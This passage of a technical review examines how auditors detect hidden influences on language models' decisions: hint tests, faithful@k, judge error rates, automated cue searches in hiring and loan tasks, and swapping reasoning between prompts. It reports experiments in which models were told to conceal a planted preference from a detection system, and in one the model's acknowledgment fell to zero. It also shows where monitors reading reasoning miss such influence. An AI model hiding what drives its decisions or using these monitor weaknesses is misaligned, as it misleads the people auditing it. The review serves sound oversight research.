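The overall scores are imprecise because cost limited each of the two datasets to 30 questions. On the social questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If a file gives both an applicant's job and salary, the model may be able to infer the removed detail from the one that remains, and both will seem unimportant.

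### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that when an explanation omits the hint, the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A language model's computation is spread over many components, and a written explanation has to compress it into a sequence of sentences, so it can leave out one factor and still describe others accurately. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way a hint could affect the answer without being mentioned. The hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case there is no obvious point at which the model would mention it.

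Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if the model omits a hint only because it is being selective, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. If the omission is a real failure of faithfulness, more attempts should not help. They sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of them acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the probability that none of k randomly chosen responses acknowledges the hint, so faithful@k is the probability that at least one does.

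The measure rose steeply for some models when the hint came from a professor. It reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. It stayed almost flat for most models when the prompt's metadata contained an answer key or black squares marked the suggested option, but for Qwen-3-32B it rose steadily with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness. They also report that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint.

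The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because faithful@k grows quickly even when acknowledgment is rare. If 10 of 100 switched responses acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure might pick out occasional faithful responses. They reply that this would produce similar growth for every hint, apart from differences in the base rate of acknowledgment, but those differences can account for the whole contrast between hints. If the model acknowledged a hint in one response in 200, faithful@16 would be only about 8%, and the curve would look almost flat.

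The scoring is a more serious problem. Zaman and Srivastava used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a response acknowledged the hint, and compared it with their own labels on 100 responses. Its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which together with the other reported figures implies these counts:

| | Judge: acknowledged | Judge: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Human: acknowledged | 5 | 11 |
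| Human: not acknowledged | 9 | 75 |

The judge found 14 acknowledgments and the humans found 16, but they agreed on only five. False alarms especially inflate faithful@k, because one among k responses is enough to count the model as acknowledging the hint. If the judge wrongly saw an acknowledgment in 9 of every 84 responses, and its errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged the hint would have a faithful@16 of about 84%. The flat curves show that false alarms can't be that common for every hint. They may well be more common for the professor hint, which models often repeat without relying on.

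Zaman and Srivastava checked that two of their other tests gave similar results on responses without any words from the hint, but they did not repeat faithful@k on those responses. When they also tried GPT-4o as the judge, it raised only one false alarm but found just four of the 16 acknowledgments.

A text that leaves out a factor is still different from one that misstates how the model decided, and a hint test cannot tell them apart. For oversight, though, the difference may not matter in practice. A compliance officer at a bank reads one explanation per loan, not 16. If the applicant's religion influenced the decision and the explanation leaves it out, the officer misses that influence, whether the omission is due to compression or to something worse.

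Gema and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge from a transcript whether a model had tailored its answer to the user's preferences. It did worse where models more often followed a preference without saying so, with a correlation of −0.54 across 32 combinations of model and type of cue. For the weaker GPT-4o mini, the correlation was −0.78. Differences between the models or cues could explain part of this pattern. All 15 models followed a preference without saying so more often when it came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the user's message contained the same text, by 3 to 21 points.

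Even in the best conditions, the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained little from reading the reasoning as well as the answer. Its chance of ranking a tailored response above an untailored one rose by at most 2 percentage points, to about 73%. Looking for signs of prejudice in the reasoning may not work well either. Rajwal and colleagues tested five models on questions about social stereotypes and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

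Zaman and Srivastava themselves call the hint test a useful measure of what a model reports, and a finding of hidden influence should be read only in that sense. Concluding that the model's explanations are false, or that it made them up afterwards, requires more evidence.

### How scoring errors move a result across a cut-off

An auditor who reports that a model "rarely" acknowledges a cue needs a limit for "rarely". Suppose the audit treats an influence as hidden if the model acknowledges the cue in fewer than 30% of the responses whose decision changed. Automated searches for cues apply a filter of this kind. The measured rate depends on the scorer's errors:

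Measured rate = (true rate × share of acknowledgments found) + ((1 − true rate) × false alarm rate)

The first two scorers below are invented, and the third has the error rates of Zaman and Srivastava's judge:

| Scorer | Acknowledgments found | False alarms | Measured, if truly 20% | Measured, if truly 35% | Measured, if truly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 2% | 18% | 29% | 41% |
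| Lenient | 95% | 15% | 31% | 43% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31% | 11% | 15% | 18% | 21% |

If the true acknowledgment rate is 35%, the influence should count as open, but the strict scorer puts the rate just below the limit and the audit reports the influence as hidden. If the true rate is 20%, the lenient scorer puts it just above the limit and the audit drops a real finding. With the third scorer, the audit would label nearly everything hidden, because even a model that acknowledged the cue every time would have a measured rate of only 31%.

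*Lie to Me* shows a similar discrepancy between methods. According to Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the professor hint in 24.2% of its switches, which would make the influence hidden. The phrase-based method found acknowledgment in all but about 14 of the model's 1,308 switches across all five hints, so its rate for the professor hint must have been far above 30%.

An auditor who has labelled a sample by hand can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false alarm rate, then dividing by the share found minus the false alarm rate. A measured 31% from the lenient scorer becomes (0.31 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 20%. For gpt-oss-20b, the scorer needs replacing because the divisor is only about 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by five, and the share found was estimated from 16 responses.

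Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The 1,000 loan files produced only 60 discordant pairs. If a perfect scorer checks one response from each pair and finds that 18 cite religion, the rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 43%. With so few responses, an auditor can read all 60 by hand, preferably with a second, independent reader, and report how often the two disagree.

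## Searching automatically for cues nobody suspected

Every audit described so far tested a cue that somebody had already thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search that proposes cues and tests them. It needs only a set of files and the ability to query the model. They ran it on seven models released in 2025, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The results for religion in Claude Sonnet 4 and for Spanish in QwQ-32B came from this search.

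### From 30 files to a list of cues

The search has six steps:

1. A clustering algorithm compares the files' embeddings and sorts the files into ten groups of similar ones. The search takes three files from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 files and proposes cues that might sway a "malicious or biased human". It never sees the audited model's answers. For each cue, it writes one instruction for adding the cue to a file, one for removing or reversing it, and one for checking whether a response mentions it.
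3. GPT-4.1-mini follows the editing instructions and writes two versions of each file.
4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per cue, from 1 to 5, on how well they isolate it. The cue survives if at least 75% of those pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The audited model decides the unedited files. If it cites a cue as a reason in more than 30% of 200 responses, the search drops that cue.
6. The audited model decides the edited pairs, starting with 200 files and doubling the number at each stage. After each stage, the search drops cues that the model acknowledges where its decisions flip, and applies McNemar's test to the rest.

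Few cues get through all six. These are the numbers for Claude Sonnet 4 in the loan task:

| Stage | Cues left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by o3 | 256 |
| Duplicates removed | 191 |
| Confounded edits removed | 152 |
| Cues often cited in ordinary files removed | 84 |
| Cues cited where decisions flipped removed | 25 |
| Statistically significant | 3 |

For hiring, the check for confounded edits removed 167 of 257 cues, because it is hard to change only one thing about a résumé. For example, edits meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's school often changed the level of the degree too, pairing a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower degree from a community college.

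Dropping cues that the model already discusses saves money, but the search then never tests whether those cues affect the model's decisions. In admissions, the filter dropped 69 of 79 cues for Grok 4.1 Fast, which openly guesses at applicants' race from their names. Arcuschin and colleagues write that Grok's underlying biases still exist, but they have no comparison of decisions to support that for these cues. The filter can also discard a hidden influence, because a model might cite a cue in 35% of ordinary files but hardly ever in the files where the cue changes its decision.

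### The definition of a hidden influence

Let b and c be the numbers of discordant pairs that go each way, as in McNemar's test. The search flags a cue if it meets two conditions:

- b and c differ by more than chance would explain, at a significance level corrected for the number of cues.
- The model acknowledges the cue in at most 30% of the b + c discordant pairs. A pair counts as acknowledged if either of its two responses cites the cue.

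The split of 45 to 15 in the 1,000 loan files meets the first condition. If the model cites religion in 9 of the 60 discordant pairs, the acknowledgment rate is 15% and the search flags the sentence. If it cites religion in 20 of them, the rate is 33% and the search discards the sentence, although the effect on applicants is the same.

The formal definition also counts a dismissal as an acknowledgment, for example a remark that religion is "not a factor". A model that was swayed by religion but always denied it would therefore never be flagged. Arcuschin and colleagues seem ambivalent about this, since they later cite Grok's remarks that demographic details are irrelevant as a reason the filter removes too much.

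The exact choice of a 30% limit matters less than it might, because only 8.2% of the 1,185 combinations of cue and model with at least one flipped decision had acknowledgment rates between 20% and 40%. The scorer, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 responses. In most of the disagreements, it marked an acknowledgment where the readers found none, so its errors should cause more missed influences than false reports.

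### Stopping early

Suppose the search tests 50 cues. The Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each at 0.001, so after all the files an estimate must lie at least 3.29 standard errors from zero. Checking the results at every stage would produce extra false positives, so the search borrows O'Brien–Fleming limits from clinical trials. These demand far stronger evidence early on. If t is the share of the available files tested so far, the estimate must lie 3.29 / √t standard errors from zero:

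| Share of files tested | Standard errors required | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.58 | 0.00000000005 |
| 50% | 4.65 | 0.000003 |
| 75% | 3.80 | 0.00014 |
| 100% | 3.29 | 0.001 |

A quarter of the way through, √t is one half, so the requirement is twice as strict as at the end. With the loan files, the auditor would have about 15 discordant pairs by then. Even if all 15 went the same way, the result would be only 3.9 standard errors from zero, which is not enough to stop the test. Halfway through, with 30 discordant pairs, stopping would require a split of 28 to 2. At the end, 43 to 17 is enough, so the actual split of 45 to 15 passes.

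The formula is slightly too lenient at the final look, where Arcuschin and colleagues leave the limit at its single-test value. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains that in a standard O'Brien–Fleming design, every limit is stricter than it would be for a single test. For a trial with five looks, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives a final threshold of about 0.04 instead of 0.05. The lenient final limit raises the false positive rate only slightly. With four evenly spaced looks, the rate per cue would be about 0.00105 instead of 0.001, and it could not exceed 0.002 with any number of looks.

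The search also stops testing a cue early, for futility, if the cue is unlikely to reach significance. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* defines conditional power as the probability of a significant result by the end of the study, given the results so far. Calculating it requires an assumption about the true effect, and the search uses the effect observed so far. It drops a cue when conditional power falls below 1%, provided there are at least 25 discordant pairs.

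Suppose the split halfway through the loan files is 18 to 12. Reaching 43 to 17 would require at least 25 of the next 30 discordant pairs to favour the sentence. If each pair has a 60% chance of doing so, matching the rate in the first half, the probability of reaching that split is about 0.6%, so the search drops the cue. For a halfway split of 20 to 10, the same calculation gives about 17%, and the search would continue.

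This rule occasionally discards a real effect. If the sentence truly won three-quarters of the discordant pairs, the halfway split would be 18 to 12 or worse about 5% of the time. At most about one in five of those audits would have gone on to reach significance, so the rule lowers power by about one percentage point. Cruder rules lose more power. In simulations from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, naive futility stopping left power far below its 80% target.

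Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that early stopping reduced the number of pairs tested per cue by about 40% and the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. The $5,000 paid for 3.9 million requests, which produced 52 flagged results at about $97 each.

Searching widely still reduces statistical power. In a separate test of 281 cues on Google's Gemma 2 9B, a 2.2-point preference for women had a p-value of 0.003. That would have been significant in an audit of gender alone, but it was above the threshold of 0.00018 required for 281 cues.

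### What the search found

The table gives the flagged effects in percentage points. Each entry names the applicants or trait the model favoured, and a range means the search flagged several cues for the same trait.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black names 3.3 | women 2.1, fluent English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | racial minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | women 5.0 | fluent English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | racial minorities 4.7–5.1 |
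| Gemini 2.5 Flash | women 2.9 | women 2.7–2.8, fluent English 2.1 | women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | women 2.8–3.0, Black names 2.8–3.4 | women 1.5–1.7 | women 2.6–2.7, racial minorities 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black names 2.7–3.1 | women 2.1 | none |
| QwQ-32B | women 3.1–3.7, Black applicants 3.5–5.1, Spanish 4.0 | women 2.2, racial minorities 2.0–2.2 | women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | women 2.8–5.1, Black names 3.0–3.7 | racial minorities 3.7–6.0, minority religions 3.7 | racial minorities 4.6 |

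Every flagged effect of gender favours women, and every flagged effect of race, ethnicity or religion favours a minority. This agrees with most of the recent hiring audits and with the direction Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they present this as a hypothesis that their data cannot test.

Only six of the 52 results concern cues outside those familiar categories: fluent English in three models, formal writing in two, and Spanish in one. Although the search was meant to find unsuspected cues, it mostly found ones people already suspected. That is some reassurance that the method works, but the search seems more useful for checking familiar concerns efficiently than for discovering new ones.

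The new cues did not carry over consistently to other tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues found no significant effect for formal writing in hiring, or for Spanish in loans and admissions. Fluent English had a 21.5-point effect in hiring, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses, so the influence was not hidden. In the loan test, Gemma 3 12B approved applications in flawless English more often than error-ridden ones, but mentioned the quality of the English in only 1% of the flipped decisions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that mentions a cue in one task will mention it in another.

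The sample size for the religion result also needs a small correction. The figure in *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives 2,500 pairs for the 3.7-point gap and its 12.4% acknowledgment rate, but the results table marks the test as stopped early, and the width of its confidence interval fits about 1,500 pairs.

### Planted effects and repeated runs

To check that the search can find known preferences, Arcuschin and colleagues planted some in Gemma 3 27B. They took 20 cues from the loan task and wrote instructions for the model to favour one side or the other. In the secret version, they also forbade the model to mention the cue and warned it that a detection system would read the response. In the overt version, they told it to be open about the preference. With two directions and two versions for each cue, there were 80 tests.

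The search flagged 34 of the 40 secret preferences (85%), always with the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 overt ones. It missed the other six because the scorer misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an acknowledgment.

These figures provide little evidence of the search's power to detect the effects in the results table. The secret instructions were always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, a far larger preference than 3 points in 100. The cues also came from the search's own list, so the test could not show whether o3 would have proposed them. All 80 tests used a cue that had an effect, so they provide no estimate of the false positive rate.

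A related experiment shows how easily a model can be made to hide an influence on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican, which raised its rate of agreement by 32 points. The model acknowledged the role in 48% of the relevant responses. When they also told it to conceal the role, the effect was 39 points and the acknowledgment rate fell to zero.

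Repeated runs gave similar but not identical lists of cues. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender effect in all five, effects of fluent English and of formal tone in four each, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. No run contradicted another. A single run can miss an influence that another finds, so a cue's absence from one list is weak evidence that it has no effect.

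### Edits that change more than the cue

Some edits that passed the quality check are doubtful. In one pair, Gemma 3 27B refused a holiday loan when the applicant wrote casually and approved it when the applicant wrote formally. But the casual applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one described a "much-needed" break with family. The model may have responded to the mention of family and the need for rest rather than to the tone.

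The check allows up to a quarter of a cue's sampled pairs to be poor. If a quarter of the pairs contained a confounded edit that turned 16% of those pairs from refusals into approvals, there would be a 4-point gap even if the cue had no effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could even affect the apparent direction of an effect, for instance if female names happen to appear with particular occupations in the files. They consider this unlikely to explain everything, because the effects are consistent across models and tasks. The consistency across models is weaker support than it appears, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the edits given to all seven models, so a flaw in those edits would reach every model. The hiring task also used only one job, a software engineering position at Meta, so it cannot show whether the preference for women depends on the occupation.

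For gender, the results themselves provide better evidence. The models favoured women both when the version with the cue was "male" and when it was "female". A general preference for the version GPT-4.1-mini had enhanced would not produce that pattern.

The Spanish result has no such protection, because its edits only add or remove a skill. In a test of how much the edits vary, Arcuschin and colleagues rewrote nine sets of résumé pairs three times each and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. These are the average effects for four of the cues:

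| Added to the résumé | Rise in interview rate |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.6 points |
| Microsoft Office skills | 1.8 points |
| Skill in operating equipment | 2.3 points |
| Willingness to relocate | 2.8 points |

On this model, adding Spanish seems to have about the same effect as adding any other line to a résumé. The flagged result came from a different model, QwQ-32B, so the comparison does not refute it, but it shows why a search needs sham edits. The follow-up that suggested an ethnic component compared Spanish with other languages. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points in four models, while French and German raised them by at most 2. However, the follow-up used only 200 pairs per comparison, none of its effects remained significant after correction, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

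### One trait, many cues

The 52 flagged results contain many duplicates. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's six results in hiring come from four cues for gender and two for Black names. One gender cue swaps pronouns, another changes first names, and another adds a phrase such as "male Director". Merging cues for the same trait leaves 31 distinct combinations of model, task and trait.

Duplicate cues are a useful check, because a conclusion that holds across several wordings is more secure. But they also increase the number of cues in the Bonferroni correction, which reduces the power to find anything else. The deduplication step removed only three of 260 proposals in hiring.

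The label "hidden" also depends heavily on wording. For Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring, the search flagged four gender cues as hidden and discarded two others because the model had supposedly acknowledged them. The different edits and checking instructions probably led to different acknowledgment rates, since the model is unlikely to both conceal the influence of gender and be open about it in the same task.

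### Why a third of the intervals include zero

In an appendix, Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 35 of the 52 flagged effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is puzzling because every flagged effect passed a test at a much stricter level than 5%.

The cause is their interval method, Agresti–Caffo, which is meant for two independent samples, such as two different sets of applicants. It ignores the pairing of the files, so its intervals are too wide.

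For the 1,000 loan files, a calculation that uses the pairing gives an interval of about 1.5 to 4.5 points for the 3-point gap. Treating the two versions as separate groups, with about half of each approved, gives a much wider interval, from about −1.4 to 7.4 points.

The published interval for Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority ethnicity is 2.7 to 9.3 points, which is too wide for a p-value of less than one in a trillion. That p-value implies about 150 discordant pairs out of 1,490, which gives a paired interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6 points. With the correct, paired method, all 52 intervals would exclude zero, so the fact that only 67% of the published intervals do is no reason to doubt the other third of the findings.

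The low power of many of the tests is a better reason to doubt the sizes of the effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that a test with 1,600 pairs at the 0.001 level would reliably detect only gaps of 4.6 points or more if 20% of pairs were discordant. The average flagged effect was 3.4 points, so the flagged effects are probably overestimates. Stopping early on a striking result inflates the estimates further.

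They nevertheless say the effects should be read as lower bounds, because the strict limits suppress borderline findings. Strict limits do make the number of findings a lower bound, but they also inflate the estimated size of each finding.

### Cues that no one proposes

The search can only test cues that o3 suggests after reading 30 files. The prompt asks for cues a biased person might pick up on, which steers o3 towards human prejudices. A model could also respond to the order of the fields in a form or to round numbers in the income box, but neither is likely to occur to someone imagining a prejudiced loan officer. o3 is also less likely to suggest a cue that is absent from the 30 files.

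One way to find unsuspected cues is to look for them in the audited model's behaviour. *BiasScope* (2026) does this for models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts with a list of known biases, alters the answers to trigger them, and asks the judge to explain the mistakes it then makes. A second model reads these explanations and proposes further biases, and BiasScope adds those that pass a test to the list for the next round.

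*RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. From 50 scored pairs of answers, it derived six suspected preferences, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A list of protected traits would not include these.

An auditor who finds candidate cues by examining the model's responses has to test them on new files, as with any pattern found by searching. Arcuschin and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they have o3 propose cues without showing it any responses.

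### Auditing with fewer queries

Besides abandoning hopeless cues early, an audit can save queries by choosing which files to send, a strategy called active auditing. Hartmann and colleagues use it to estimate how much better a model ranks examples from one group than from another, measured as the difference between the two groups' AUCs. A group's AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example from that group a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In hate speech detection, this is the probability that a hateful comment about the group scores higher than a harmless one.

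The method starts with a small varied sample of scored texts and then repeats these steps:

1. Train two small language models to reproduce all the scores seen so far. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
2. Take the two gaps as the ends of an interval for the true gap.
3. Query the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, since those scores should narrow the interval fastest.

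Hartmann and colleagues tested it on a hate speech classifier in which they had planted a gap of about 0.14, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They counted the queries needed to bring the average error below a target, and compared active selection with random sampling that preserved the mix of groups:

| Task | Target error | Active selection | Random sampling |
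|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving was 41-fold, but that was for the classifier with the large planted gap. For GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was fivefold at the stricter target. The looser target means little for this model because its true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would already be within 0.05.

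The intervals were also unreliable for GPT-4.1-mini, containing the true gap in only 33% to 37% of rounds, compared with more than 95% for the hate speech classifier. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the small models and the much larger one they imitated, and advise against treating such intervals as a guarantee.

Active auditing of this kind could not replace the search for hidden influences. It needs the correct answer and a group label for every text, which a lender's applications lack. It also compares texts about different people, so it does not isolate the effect of a cue, and it does not examine the model's stated reasons.

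Other methods save queries by deciding as they go when to stop. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, set a tolerance for the gap between two groups' approval rates and examine one file at a time until the evidence supports either compliance or a violation. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, their audits often used up the whole query budget without reaching a conclusion.

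*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor more freedom by treating a test as a series of bets that are fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis is true. For the loan files, the auditor could start with one unit of money and bet half of the current total that each discordant pair will favour the religious version. A correct bet multiplies the total by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. If religion has no effect, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, whenever the auditor decides to stop. A split of 45 to 15 turns one unit into about 2,560, so it would pass even with 50 cues.

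Zhou and colleagues use such bets to look for groups of cases in which a system performs badly, and the auditor can use earlier results to choose each group. Sometimes 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. They also prove that passing such an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists.

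## Whether the cue acts through the written reasoning

When a model reasons before it decides, a cue can affect the decision by changing the reasoning. It can also affect the decision without changing the reasoning, because the model still has the cue in its prompt when it answers.

The difference matters to anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning. Suppose a sentence about religion leads a lender's model to write more about an applicant's steady income and less about their debts. Someone who compared many files could notice the shift, even if the reasoning never mentioned religion. If the cue affects the decision without changing the reasoning, reading the reasoning won't reveal it. An auditor can measure the effect through each route without the model's weights, using causal mediation analysis.

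### Swapping the reasoning between prompts

The auditor first collects the reasoning that the model writes for a loan file without the cue, and the reasoning it writes for the same file with the cue. The auditor then combines each version of the prompt with each kind of reasoning and asks only for the final decision. In this invented example, the cells show the probability of approval:

| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
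|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are ordinary runs. The other two are swaps, which show what happens when only the prompt or only the reasoning changes:

- Direct effect (only the prompt changes) = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15
- Indirect effect (only the reasoning changes) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- Total effect (both change) = 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45

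The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction: the cue in the prompt has more effect when the reasoning already favors the same answer. The share of the effect that passes through the reasoning therefore depends on which prompt the auditor holds fixed. With the cue-free prompt, changing the reasoning adds 0.20, or 44% of the total. With the cue in the prompt, the same change adds 0.30, or 67%. An auditor who reports all four cells doesn't have to choose between these two figures.

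The model writes a different text on every run, so the auditor needs many texts written with the cue and many written without it. As a control, the auditor can swap two texts written without the cue. These swaps should change nothing on average, and the spread of their effects shows how much texts differ by chance.

The auditor also must not choose texts by their conclusions. Suppose the auditor picks texts that ended in approval from the runs with the cue, and texts that ended in refusal from the runs without it. A text that argues for approval will usually lead to approval in either prompt, so the swap would show a large indirect effect even if religion had no influence.

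### The access a swap requires

To run a swap, the auditor has to supply text in place of the model's own reasoning, and needs either token probabilities or many repeated decisions. With 100 decisions per cell, the direct effect in the example would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points and the interaction about 9, so the auditor could not distinguish an interaction of 10 points from chance.

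Open-weight models allow all of this, but the large closed services do not. OpenAI returns the raw reasoning only in encrypted form, so an auditor cannot read, shorten or replace it. Anthropic also encrypts its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that prevents auditors from moving reasoning from one prompt to another. When a customer sends reasoning back, the service verifies that it comes with the same prompt that produced it. If the prompt has changed, the service returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the reasoning and lets the model answer without it.

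The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 and, on four other models, to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, which they could do by editing a conversation so that Claude prints it. The check also affects auditors because their experiment requires the same edit.

Pasting reasoning into the prompt is not an adequate substitute for inserting it in the model's own reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the same instruction to leave Lincoln off a list in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the request to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to it as something in "the assistant's think section". The model treated the idea as its own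 only when the instruction was in the reasoning itself.

### Direct and indirect effects by type of hint

Zaman and Srivastava applied the swap to exam questions with hints, using reasoning that did not mention the hint. They gave three small models questions from three datasets and measured the probability of the hinted answer. The balance between the two routes depended on the hint:

- **A professor's opinion.** The indirect effect was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and often about as large as the direct effect. For Gemma 3 4B the direct effect was larger on two datasets, and for Llama 3 8B the indirect effect was larger on two.
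- **An answer key in the metadata.** The direct effect was generally larger.
- **Black squares marking the suggested option.** The indirect effect was generally larger.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an answer key states the answer, so the model barely needs its reasoning, whereas a subtler hint has to affect the answer through the reasoning. They also ran a cruder test on two larger models, keeping the hint but replacing the reasoning with three dots, and the results fit this explanation. When the hint was black squares, the answer changed in up to 72% of cases, so the model had depended on the written reasoning. The answer hardly ever changed when the hint was an answer key, except for Qwen-3-32B on one dataset.

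Qwen-3-32B was also the exception in the swaps. With the answer key, its indirect effects were negative on both datasets tested, so the reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A negative indirect effect cannot be larger than the answer's initial probability, so if the model would otherwise choose the hinted option 10% of the time, the new reasoning can lower that by at most 10 points. But it can cancel a positive direct effect, and an auditor who measured only the total could miss both. It could also mislead a reader, who would see arguments against an answer that the hint was directly making more likely.

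Zaman and Srivastava add that silent reasoning can work by making the other options less likely, not only by making the hinted option more likely. These would be the same thing if the model always chose one of the listed options, so any difference between them must come from probability the model gave to tokens outside the list.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate the indirect effects. First, based on the hand-labelled sample, about 13% of the texts that gpt-oss-20b classified as silent did acknowledge the hint, and a text that cites a professor's opinion will carry that opinion into another prompt. Second, Zaman and Srivastava were trying to explain cases where the answer had changed, and reasoning from such cases tends to favour the hinted option. Both problems apply to all three hints, though perhaps not equally, so the contrast between types of hint is more informative than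 the size of any one effect.

### Transplanting the reasoning sentence by sentence

A full swap does not show where in the reasoning the cue takes effect. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model will nearly always answer B, whatever came before. *Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, therefore transplants the text a little at a time.

They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 exam questions with and without a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, running each version 100 times. They kept 40 questions where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each, they picked one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and then:

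1. cut the text off after its first sentence
2. attached that sentence to the question without the hint, as the start of the model's reasoning
3. let the model finish 100 times and counted how often it chose the hinted answer
4. repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a sharp jump at any one sentence, such as an early misreading of the question or an obvious error near the end. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each step, the hint slightly biases which fact the model recalls or whether it reconsiders.

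The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer. If the hint raised that answer's share from 30% to 40%, three-quarters of the texts that reached it would have done so anyway. Ordinary reasoning towards a wrong answer might produce the same gradual rise. To control for this, the researchers would need to transplant texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

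Another of their results avoids this problem because it does not depend on which texts the researchers selected. Across all the texts, the word "Wait", which often marks a point where the model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran the same kind of transplant on the same model with two kinds of cue. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other simply stated that the wrong answer was correct. They used 20 silent texts for each, cut them every four sentences and sampled 30 completions at each cut. The median text made the wrong answer at least 50% likely after 35% of its length with the fabricated claim, and after 72% with the bare assertion.

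False evidence gives the model something to reason from, so an early effect makes sense. The late effect of the assertion is harder to interpret, because a model may simply tend to commit to an answer late, and Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they also lack the control with cue-free texts.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, transplanting reasoning that had resisted the cue into prompts that contained the cue. By the end of the transplanted reasoning, the median probability of the wrong answer had fallen to 3% when the cue was fabricated evidence, but only to 28% when it was the assertion. The assertion therefore seems to keep a considerable direct effect even after reasoning that leads to a different answer.

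*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides other evidence for a direct route. In 100 examples, adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even in the 37 where the model already agreed with the cue. This result is also compatible with nudged reasoning, because reasoning written under a cue's influence might be enough to change the answer on its own, yet matter less while the cue is still in the prompt.

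If influence builds up in small steps, it should be hard to spot in a single text, and Linzmayer and Elhadad found that it was. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to rate how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced each text. It rated an influenced text above a clean one 78% of the time when the reasoning mentioned the cue and 59% of the time when it didn't, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

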